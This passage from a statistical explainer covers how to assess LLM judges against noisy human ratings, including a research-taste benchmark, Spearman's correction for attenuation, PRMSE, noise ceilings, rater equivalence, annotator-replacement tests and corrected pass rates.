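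They tested how well other researchers agreed with these labels. For each proposal in a pair, they drew a random score from the researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, then checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the label on 77% of 85 pairs, leaving out seven ties. This is a proper fresh rating because the researchers who supplied it had no say in which pairs passed the filters and did not need to be confident.

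The two scores often came from different people, one of whom might be stricter, so the 77% probably understates how often someone who had scored both proposals would agree. In a blog post about the benchmark, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where the same person had scored both. The choice of which pairs to drop to meet the ten-appearance limit matters about as much, since dropping others at random would have given anything from 70% to 82%.

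However, one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four supplied none. A model's score therefore depends heavily on two people's tastes, although other researchers share them to a fair extent. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' other ratings, one model, Kimi K3, improved from 59% to 66%. But the models' explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher liked.

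### How the models did

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst agreed on 41%. With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so only Fable 5's score was any evidence of doing better than chance.

In their blog post, Baig and colleagues add that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If both figures describe the same setting, Fable 5 was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Random error in the labels could not produce a score that low, because it pulls scores towards 50%. The researchers were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. The models had the same instructions but still weighed this heavily, and hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by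 17 points.

Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were among the leading models on general tests of completing tasks independently. Rater noise does not explain these results, because the correction leaves 50% unchanged and lowers anything below it. General ability does not seem to be enough to make a model agree with these researchers.

### Correcting the 60%

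To estimate how much of Fable 5's disagreement could come from bad labels, suppose that every label in the benchmark is equally likely to be wrong and that all errors are independent. On the correlation scale for agreement rates, the 77% agreement between labels and comparison ratings becomes 0.54, and Fable 5's 60% agreement with the labels becomes 0.20. If the label and the comparison rating are equally reliable, each correlates with the right choice at √0.54 = 0.73. Dividing 0.20 by 0.73 gives 0.27, which is an accuracy of 64%. Under these assumptions, bad labels would account for about 4 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement.

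They are unlikely to be equally reliable. Each label comes from a confident researcher who saw a gap of at least two points. The comparison rating comes from researchers of any confidence, and often combines two people's use of the scale. Write e for the share of labels that are wrong and f for the share of comparison ratings that are wrong. The agreement figure then gives only a product:

0.54 = (1 − 2e) × (1 − 2f)

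The correction for the model needs 1 − 2e alone, and many values fit:

| Wrong labels | Wrong comparison ratings | Fable 5's corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 61% |
| 13% | 13% | 64% |
| 23% | 0% | 69% |

Every row predicts the same 77% agreement between researchers. The upper rows seem more plausible given how Baig and colleagues chose the labels, and in those rows the correction makes little difference.

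A third source of ratings would settle the question, as in Cohen's method for three raters. If two new raters each agreed with the labels on 77% of pairs and with each other on 70%, the labels would correlate with the right choice at 0.54 / √0.40 = 0.85, and Fable 5's corrected accuracy would be 62%. The final scores of the other discussion pair can't be used this way because those two researchers had talked to each other, but their scores from before the discussion might be usable.

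Assuming equal error rates is no safer here than it was for other pairwise data. Researchers would also agree 77% of the time if 54% of the pairs had an answer that every researcher could see, and the rest had no right answer, so that researchers chose between the responses at random. Fable 5 would then be right on 69% of the pairs that have an answer.

Sampling error is larger than any of these adjustments. With 92 pairs, the 60% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and somewhat more in practice because the pairs share proposals. If labels and comparison ratings are equally reliable, correction changes an interval of 50% to 70% into one of 50% to 77%. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, the upper end would be 87%. The 77% agreement between labels and comparison ratings also has sampling error, which would widen these intervals further.

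Comparing the model with the researchers is much easier. Label errors shrink both scores towards 50% by the same factor, so the ratio of the model's margin over chance to the researchers' is 10 to 27 in every row. The correction raises both scores but cannot close the gap.

The correction can appear to close the gap if it uses the wrong reliability. The researchers' original agreement of 53% corresponds to a reliability of 0.06. Dividing 0.20 by the square root of 0.06 would raise Fable 5's 60% to 91%, but the score comes from only the clearest pairs, while the reliability comes from all of them.

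### Did the models get a fair chance?

One reader of the benchmark objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models could not, and that people agreed better than chance only after discussion. One of the benchmark's creators accepted both points but replied that the principled way to give a model more help is to vary how much it reasons, because a good reasoning model should be able to use the extra reasoning better than a script that makes it imitate a discussion. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, but the other models did not benefit in the same way. The creator granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. The creator had left this out because each label took two people less than an hour each.

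The paper's figures partly support the objection. Baig and colleagues also applied the confidence and score-gap filters to ratings made before the discussions. For proposals from different questions, agreement between researchers was 59% before discussion and 79% after. Fable 5's 60% therefore looks similar to what a confident researcher achieves without discussion. The comparison is loose because the earlier ratings produce different labels on different pairs. A direct test would score the researchers' first judgements against the final labels.

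Another reader doubted that either the researchers or Fable 5 had given a considered opinion, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure is correct, since the researchers spent 90 minutes rating and 60 minutes discussing 15 proposals. The true score behind TASTE is therefore the average of fairly quick opinions, and a model that thought harder than the researchers might lose points for it.

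There is some evidence that agreement with researchers misses part of what matters. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models by the results of their experiments. The model designs experiments on a set problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score reflects how much computation the model needs to match an expert. Over eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal supplies the research problem, whereas the TASTE researchers' judgements were in large part about whether a problem was worth working on, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. But a score near chance on TASTE can't establish that a model has poor research judgement in general.

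### Keeping the disputed items

TASTE does support a narrower claim about whether a model can detect the large differences in quality that experienced researchers see, and how it compares with another researcher on the same pairs. A model that cannot detect these differences is unlikely to predict the same researchers' judgments on closer pairs.

These results don't show how often a model would agree with researchers in ordinary use, because ordinary comparisons are rarely this clear. Of about 8,500 comparisons between proposals from different questions that Baig and colleagues analysed after discussion, only 135 had both strong confidence and a two-point gap. They still had good reason to filter. Where two researchers agree only 53% of the time, the ceiling for a perfect judge is somewhere between 53% and 62%. That leaves so little room between good and bad judges that a test would need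 thousands of pairs to distinguish them.

Elangovan and colleagues keep the disputed items and report the judge's performance separately for each level of human agreement. In two of their datasets, MNLI and SNLI, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The automated judge was Claude Sonnet 3, now an old model.

| Dataset and human vote | Share of items | Judge agrees with the majority | Estimate for a new person |
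|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, unanimous | 58% | 89% | 92% |
| MNLI, four to one | 25% | 78% | 76% |
| MNLI, closer | 16% | 61% | |
| SNLI, unanimous | 55% | 80% | 91% |
| SNLI, four to one | 28% | 76% | 79% |
| SNLI, closer | 15% | 61% | |

On SNLI, the judge again looks nearly as good as a person overall, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.63 for the judge and 0.68 for a person. It looks much worse on the unanimous items, where it scores 0.69 and a person scores 1. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern with three models, and also on ratings of summaries and preferences between chatbot answers. They warn that noisy labels can hide a judge's errors in this way.

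The selection itself fixes the human figure at 1, though, so the last column of the table gives a rough substitute, which Elangovan and colleagues do not calculate. It treats one of the five labels as a new person's and compares it with the other four. In MNLI, the five labels are unanimous on 58% of items and split four to one on another 25%. The other four labels therefore agree with each other on all of the 58% and on a fifth of the 25%, where the hidden label is the odd one out. This means the hidden label matches a unanimous four in 58 / (58 + 5) = 92% of cases. The same method covers the items where the other four split three to one. These estimates assume interchangeable raters and are a little low, since four labels are weaker evidence than five.

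By this standard, the warning holds for SNLI, where the judge was at least 11 points worse than a new person on the clearest items but only about 3 points worse on the four-to-one items. On MNLI, the judge's apparent shortfall on the clear items shrinks from 11 points when compared with perfect agreement to roughly 3 when compared with a new person.

Identifying disputed items requires human labels, because rerunning the judge will not reveal them. On the MNLI items with the closest votes, chance-corrected agreement between people was 0.04, but the judge's repeated answers agreed with each other at 0.93, even at a temperature setting meant to make them vary. For ratings that depend on personal perception, such as how readable a text is, Elangovan and colleagues compare the distribution of the judge's ratings with the distribution of people's, without reducing either to a majority.

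Sorting items by rater agreement requires enough raters per item to distinguish clear cases from chance agreement. Four raters tossing coins would be unanimous on one pair in eight, so with agreement as low as it was among the safety researchers, many "unanimous" pairs would be ones the raters agreed on by chance. A developer can use some raters' labels to sort the items and other raters' labels to score the judge within each group. Some items will still be in the wrong group, but the sorting will not inflate the agreement measured in each group.

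## How precise the correction is, and what can replace it

A reliability is an estimate from a limited number of double-labelled items, and any error in it carries over into the corrected correlation. Most of the examples so far left this error out.

### How far off the corrected value can be

Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.40 with single human ratings of 100 items, and the ratings of two people who both labelled another 100 items from the same population correlate at 0.30. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √0.30 = 0.73.

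The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far it typically falls from the value that unlimited data would give. For a correlation r from n items it is about (1 − r²) / √(n − 1), which is 0.084 for the 0.40 and 0.091 for the 0.30. Dividing by √0.30 enlarges the first of these errors to 0.154. The second has a smaller effect because the formula takes a square root, so a reliability that is 10% too low makes the corrected value only about 5% too high. If c is the corrected correlation, ρ the reliability and SE a standard error, then

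SE(c) = √[SE(r)² / ρ + c² × SE(ρ)² / (4ρ²)]

In the example, the standard error is √(0.154² + 0.111²) = 0.19. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.36 to 1.10, so we can't tell from these 200 items whether the judge is poor or perfect.

Leaving out the second term, which accounts for uncertainty in the reliability, narrows the interval to 0.43 to 1.03. The Hunter–Schmidt interval, the usual method in psychology, omits this term. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) compared that method with one that includes it. In simulations with heavy-tailed data, a true value of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.60, Hunter–Schmidt intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 52 to 82% of the time. The intervals that included the term did so 87 to 92% of the time.

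Beyond some point, collecting more single labels stops helping. If the judge's correlation were estimated from 10,000 items but the reliability still from 100, the interval would be 0.51 to 0.95, and nearly all of that width would be due to uncertainty in the reliability estimate. A developer in this position should spend the remaining budget on second ratings.

The formula is also only approximate, because the uncertainty is lopsided. The reliability of 0.30 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.48. If the observed correlation is held at 0.40, the corrected value is 0.58 with a reliability of 0.48 and 1.15 with a reliability of 0.12, so it could be much further above 0.73 than below it.

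### Resampling the items

The correlation and the reliability usually come from the same items. The two estimates then tend to rise and fall together, because a sample in which the first rater happened to be accurate raises both, and so their ratio varies less. With 100 shared items and normally distributed scores, the interval shrinks to about 0.42 to 1.04. Correlating the judge's scores with each of the two ratings and averaging the results, as Spearman recommended, shrinks it further, to about 0.49 to 0.97, without any new labels.

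The bootstrap accounts for this without a formula. The researcher draws 100 items at random from her 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She keeps each item's ratings and judge score together, and recalculates the correlation, the reliability, and the corrected correlation. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the corrected correlations as the interval, which can be asymmetric around the estimate.

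Both numbers have to be recalculated each time. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) points out that one published bootstrap method for corrected correlations treats the reliabilities as known, which defeats much of the purpose. (Moss, who wrote that note, proposed a different interval in it and later described his proposal, in *Correction for attenuation*, as "extremely conservative and basically useless".)

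Some resamples may have a reliability of zero or less, which makes the corrected agreement undefined because the correction divides by the square root of reliability. Dropping these resamples would make the interval too narrow, because they are the ones in which the labels carry the least information. It is safer to count them as having no upper limit. Resampling items also doesn't account for the choice of raters. If three people supplied all the ratings, the interval describes agreement with those three. Generalizing to a larger pool requires more raters, who should be resampled too.

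### Values above 1

A corrected correlation exceeds 1 whenever the observed correlation is larger than the square root of the estimated reliability. This can happen by chance alone. If the true corrected correlation for the judge in the example were 0.73, roughly one in ten studies of this size would still produce a value above 1. If the judge were perfect, about half of all studies would produce a value above 1.

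A corrected value above 1 can also mean that an assumption is wrong. In earlier examples, a reliability from the wrong set of items gave 1.06, and a reward model that had memorized its labels gave 1.41. The interval helps to distinguish a wrong assumption from noise. A value of 1.4 with an interval of 0.7 to 2.1 may be only noise, but the same value with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5 is strong evidence that something is wrong with the inputs.

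Reporting every such value as 1 hides the difference and makes a failed correction look like a perfect judge. Cutting off the interval at 1 has a similar effect. In one of Moss's examples, an observed correlation of 0.6 and two reliabilities of 0.5 give a corrected value of 1.2. The full interval runs from 0.84 to 1.56, but the cut one runs from 0.84 to 1, which looks precise.

The problem gets much worse when reliability is low. *Measured or Real?* correlated two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes. Spearman's formula gave values above 1 or below −1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Both measures came from the same training runs, so shared errors probably contributed, but a value that large requires a reliability estimate very close to zero.

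The paper also proves that the formula's mean squared error is infinite, even when separate training runs supply the correlation and the reliabilities. The square of the corrected value has the estimated reliability in its denominator. If that estimate can take any value just above zero, rare enormous results make the average infinite.

This is less of a concern in a well-designed study. For normally distributed scores, the same paper gives an exact formula for the chance that an estimated reliability is zero or negative. If the true reliability is 0.30 and each item has two ratings, that chance is about 9% with 20 items, 1.5% with 50 and 0.1% with 100.

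The paper's remedy is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide using the upper ends of their confidence intervals. With 500 simulated units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 for the uncorrected correlation to 0.048. In the running example, dividing by √0.48 instead of √0.30 would give 0.58, a cautious estimate that probably understates the judge's agreement with human raters.

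Other papers show the instability without trying to remove it. In one analysis in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, 42% of bootstrap resamples gave a corrected correlation above 1 when the reliabilities were not adjusted with the Spearman–Brown formula. The reliability estimate for the human ratings in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* is so uncertain that the correction could multiply a correlation by anything from about 2.5 to 7.

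### One judge, several questions

Other methods use the same ratings to answer different questions. Here is what they would conclude about the judge in the example, ignoring sampling error:

| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How closely does the judge track the pool's average opinion? | Corrected correlation | 0.73 |
| How close are its scores to the true scores, as they stand? | PRMSE | 0.53 at most |
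| How high could any judge's correlation with these labels be? | Noise ceiling | 0.55 |
| How many raters is the judge worth? | Rater equivalence | 2.7 |
| Could it take a rater's place? | Alternative annotator test | Probably, with enough items |
| What average score would people have given? | Correction of the judge's average | The correlations don't determine this |

The judge looks middling on the first two lines and rather good on the fourth and fifth. These results are consistent, because a judge can easily outperform one noisy rater and still be well short of perfect.

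### PRMSE: how close the scores are to the true scores

A correlation ignores constant differences and differences in spread. That is a drawback if the scores will be compared with a fixed pass mark. Proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, counts those differences as errors. If J is the judge's score and T the true score, then

PRMSE = 1 − average of (J − T)² / variance of T

A perfect judge gets 1. A judge that gives every item the average true score gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value.

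Nobody can observe T, but the same trick as in Spearman's formula gets around this. If human errors are random and unrelated to the judge's scores, they add the error variance both to the average squared difference between judge and rating and to the variance of the ratings. Subtracting it from both gives

PRMSE = 1 − [average of (J − X)² − error variance] / [variance of X − error variance]

where X is the human rating. The error variance comes from double-labelled items, as before.

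In the first example, the true scores of the eight essays and the errors both had a variance of 21. A judge that gave each essay its true score plus five points would have a corrected correlation of 1. Its average squared difference from the ratings would be 25 + 21 = 46. Subtracting the error variance leaves 25, so its PRMSE would be 1 − 25 / 21 = −0.19. The negative value means that giving every essay the average mark would be more accurate.

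PRMSE is closely related to the squared corrected correlation. Let c be the single-corrected correlation, k the judge's standard deviation divided by that of the true scores, and b the difference between their means in standard deviations of the true scores. Expanding the square gives

PRMSE = c² − (c − k)² − b²

PRMSE equals c² if the judge's average score is right and the spread of its scores is c times that of the true scores. Otherwise PRMSE is lower, so it penalizes a judge whose scores are too spread out, even if the judge ranks the items well.

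Loukina and colleagues included such systems in a simulation of 10,000 responses, 200 human raters and 25 automated scorers. The scorers they labelled "poor" had a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores, but their errors varied as much as the true scores did, so k = 1.41 and the formula gives a PRMSE of 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Moving all their scores halfway towards the average would have raised the PRMSE to 0.50 without changing the correlation. A low PRMSE can therefore come from a scale that is easy to fix, so the correlation is worth reporting beside it.

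The simulation also tested whether PRMSE removes the effect of noisy labels. One scorer explained 80% of the variance in the true scores, but only 43% to 71% of the variance in the average of two human ratings, depending on how well the raters agreed. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. When different scorers were evaluated against raters of different quality, PRMSE ranked the groups of scorers correctly. A common adjustment for rater quality, which subtracts each scorer's correlation with human raters from the correlation between the raters, ranked some nearly perfect scorers below mediocre ones.

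That is a fair test of the arithmetic, though the simulated raters had the random, independent errors that the theory assumes. It also shows how many second ratings the method needs. This table gives the gap between the highest and lowest PRMSE that Loukina and colleagues got for a single scorer when they varied which pair of raters supplied the labels:

| Correlation between raters | 100 double-labelled responses | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
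|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Precision depended on the number of double-labelled responses, not their share of the dataset. They recommend double-labelling at least 1,000 responses, chosen at random, or perhaps 500 if raters correlate above 0.65. With 100 double-labelled responses and the noisiest raters, some PRMSE values were around 1.6. They take any value above 1 as a sign that the sample is too small. With real raters, such a value could also mean that the judge shares their errors, because shared errors bring its scores closer to the ratings than independent errors would allow.

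*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* applied PRMSE to four language models that graded answers from Massachusetts school tests. The values ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 in mathematics and from 0.73 to 0.86 in science. In English they ranged from 0.20 (GPT-5 Mini on writing) to 0.94 (Claude Sonnet 4 on reading).

Each figure is based on 110 to 310 responses. The simulation suggests that the gap in reading between Claude Sonnet 4 (0.94) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.83) could easily be noise, especially because the two figures cover different numbers of responses. GPT-5 Mini's 0.30 in reading is too far below both for noise to explain, unless the human markers were very inconsistent.

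### A ceiling for uneven ratings

The usual formulas for a noise ceiling assume that every item has the same number of ratings and that raters are equally noisy on all items. Public datasets often violate both assumptions. In MovieLens, a set of film ratings, films have between 5 and 583 ratings each. Cumlin, whose ceilings for subsets of speech clips came up earlier, derived an estimate of the ceiling that requires neither assumption.

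For each item, take the variance of its individual ratings and divide it by the number of ratings. This estimates the noise left in that item's average. The mean of these values over all items is the noise variance of the whole set of labels, and

ceiling = √(1 − mean noise variance / variance of the item averages)

Suppose that single ratings have an error variance of 1.2, and that half the items have 3 ratings and the rest have 12. The noise variance is 0.4 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, with a mean of 0.25. If the item averages have a variance of 1, the ceiling is √0.75 = 0.87. Dividing 1.2 by the average number of ratings, 7.5, would instead give a noise variance of 0.16 and a ceiling of 0.92, which is too high.

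To test the estimate, Cumlin randomly split the raters in each of four datasets into halves. The square of the ceiling is the reliability of the labels, so the squared ceiling estimated from the first half should predict the correlation between the halves.

| Dataset | Predicted from one half | Correlation between halves | Standard intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
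| MovieLens (films) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| MERP (emotion in music) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The predictions were good, and their advantage over the standard measure was largest for MovieLens, where the numbers of ratings are most unequal. The estimate for SOMOS was a little low. When Cumlin split each item's ratings in half instead of splitting the raters, the prediction and the result were both 0.28.

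Cumlin also reports a covariance of less than 10⁻¹⁸ between the errors of the two halves, and takes this as evidence that the errors were independent. Any covariance estimated from real ratings would have far more sampling noise than that, so the tiny value probably results from how the calculation works. The match between predicted and observed correlations is better evidence, but two halves of one pool would also match if the whole pool shared a bias.

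Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with 3 ratings each. That is enough to calculate the ceiling, but the estimate would be very uncertain if the raters are noisy. Dividing a judge's correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate that still needs a confidence interval, which can also be calculated with the bootstrap.

### How many raters the judge is worth

The formula for the number of raters, which gave 3.7 for Uehara's speaking test, gives 2.7 for the running example. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on the corrected correlation. With the reliability held at 0.30, the corrected correlation's interval of 0.36 to 1.10 corresponds to anything from a third of a rater to infinitely many.

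Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, define rater equivalence without a correction. They set aside some raters' labels for scoring and use the others to form panels of one, two, three or more people. They then score each panel's combined answer, and the judge's answer, against the labels set aside. Plotting the panels' scores against panel size gives a curve they call the power curve, and the judge's rater equivalence is the panel size at which this curve reaches the judge's score. In their illustration, a classifier that scores slightly below a panel of two has a rater equivalence of 1.96.

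Because the judge and the panels are scored against the same noisy labels, nobody has to estimate how noisy the labels are. But the result depends on how a panel combines its answers. A crude method such as majority vote can discard information, which weakens the panels and makes the judge look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues therefore provide a method that turns the panel's answers into a probability for the next rater's answer, and prove that it is optimal for one common scoring rule.

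They also advise against scoring a judge against a majority vote when raters can reasonably disagree. Suppose that for each item, 60% of people would say "yes", and a judge always says "yes". The judge agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but it nearly always agrees with the majority of a large panel. Scoring the judge against one rater at a time and averaging the results gives 60%.

If each item has an objectively correct answer, they think it is unsafe to adjust the score without knowing how the judge's errors relate to the raters'. Without that knowledge, the true accuracy of the InstructGPT reward models could be anywhere between 56% and 89%. The same objection applies to Spearman's correction. Rater equivalence avoids it only because it does not claim to measure correctness.

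Rater equivalence also depends on how reliable the raters are, so a high value may reflect a good judge or unreliable raters. A judge with a corrected correlation of 0.73 is equivalent to 2.7 raters whose reliability is 0.30, but to only about three-quarters of a rater whose reliability is 0.60.

### Whether the judge can take a rater's place

A developer may only want to know whether she can stop hiring annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for that decision. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

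The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, on each item, whether the model or the omitted annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both. A significance test then determines whether the model does as well as the omitted annotator, with an allowance in the model's favor because people cost more. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The model passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

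A model can therefore pass without being as good as a person. Suppose there are no ties, and an expert is closer to her colleagues on 58% of items while the model is closer on 42%. The difference is 16 points, so the model would pass with enough items.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot conversations) or SummEval (ratings of summaries), but nearly all passed on four other datasets. They also report how often a model was at least as close to the other annotators as a randomly chosen annotator was. GPT-4o was at least as close on 77% of the MT-Bench items but beat none of the three experts, because the 77% includes ties.

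On SummEval, this second measure scored Mistral-7B above GPT-4o, at 0.62 against 0.48, even though Mistral-7B's ratings correlated far less with people's, at 0.12 against 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some ratings being much more common than others. A judge that usually gives the most common rating will often be close to the human ratings, even if it barely distinguishes good summaries from bad ones.

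The test also requires annotators who label many of the same items, and crowdsourced datasets often lack them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes if the replacement lowers agreement among the three labels by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, allowing for sampling error.

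Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt that asked the model to reason first, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each model. Every model passed on the restaurant reviews in the CEBaB dataset, but none passed on four other datasets, including one about persuasion. Models that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has correct answers to check against. People sorted its small photographs into categories with an average accuracy of 94%. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, though people agree unusually well on such photographs.

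The allowance is larger when people agree less. Suppose raters correlate with each other at 0.30, as in the running example, and the panel's agreement is the average correlation across its three pairs. The allowance is a tenth of 0.70, so the panel's agreement may drop to 0.23. Two of the three pairs include the judge, so the judge only needs to correlate with people at about 0.20, or 0.36 after correction. If raters correlated with each other at 0.80, the judge would need a correlation of 0.77 with them before correction.

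By the same calculation, a judge that answered at random could pass with unlimited items once human agreement fell below about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random judges began to pass when agreement was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and warn that a pass may not mean much for the datasets below that level. Even when agreement is 0.3, the corrected correlation is worth reporting alongside the test result.

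### Correcting an average score

Often the judge is used only to measure another model, for instance by the share of that model's answers it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* how the judge's mistakes distort that share. In their example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). If half the answers are correct, it passes 60% of all answers. If 90% are correct, it passes 84%, so an improvement of 40 percentage points would look like one of 24.

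A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 reverses this:

true share = (share the judge passes + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 60% passed, this gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. The two rates come from a sample that people labelled, and Lee and colleagues provide an interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates.

Prediction-powered inference instead averages the judge's scores over all the items, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* finds that this is often but not always more precise for the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled items differ from the rest, for example because they contain more wrong answers. The older formula still works then, as long as the judge's sensitivity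 and specificity are the same in both sets.

A good correlation does not replace such a correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that judges with high scores on standard agreement measures can still produce many false findings of a difference between systems. In some cases, this risk was greatest when agreement was high. A corrected average also does not show that the judge can tell which individual answers are good.

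These methods treat the human labels as the truth. For ratings on a numerical scale this does little harm, because random errors that average zero leave the average rating unchanged. For pass/fail labels, random errors can bias the estimate. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, and people mislabel 15% of the correct answers and 15% of the incorrect ones. They will pass 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of the answers. Both methods will then estimate 71%, the share of answers people would pass, instead of the 80% that are correct. More labels will make that estimate more precise but won't move it closer to 80%.

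### What a study should report

Readers need the raw correlation first, with the number of items and the number of ratings averaged per item. Unlike the corrected correlation, it doesn't depend on the model of true scores and errors, and anyone who prefers a different reliability estimate can use it to redo the correction.

Researchers should describe how they measured reliability as well as report its value. The description should include whether the second ratings came from the same people or from others, how long after the first ratings they were made, and whether the raters had seen the judge's scores or talked to each other. It should also include the number of double-labelled items, how the researchers chose the items for each figure, and whether they dropped any for being unclear or disputed.

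The corrected value should come with a statement of whose opinion it refers to and whether it corrects for noise in the judge, followed by an interval that includes the uncertainty in the reliability. For the running example, a report might read:

On a random sample of 100 of the model's answers, the judge's scores from one run correlated at 0.40 with single human ratings. On a second random sample of 100, the ratings of two people who worked independently and had not seen the judge's scores correlated at 0.30. The estimated correlation between the judge's scores from one run and the average opinion of such raters is 0.73 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.10).

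If the corrected value or the upper end of its interval is above 1, researchers should report it unchanged. If the interval for the reliability reaches zero, the data do not support a correction, and researchers should report the raw correlation and collect more ratings per item.
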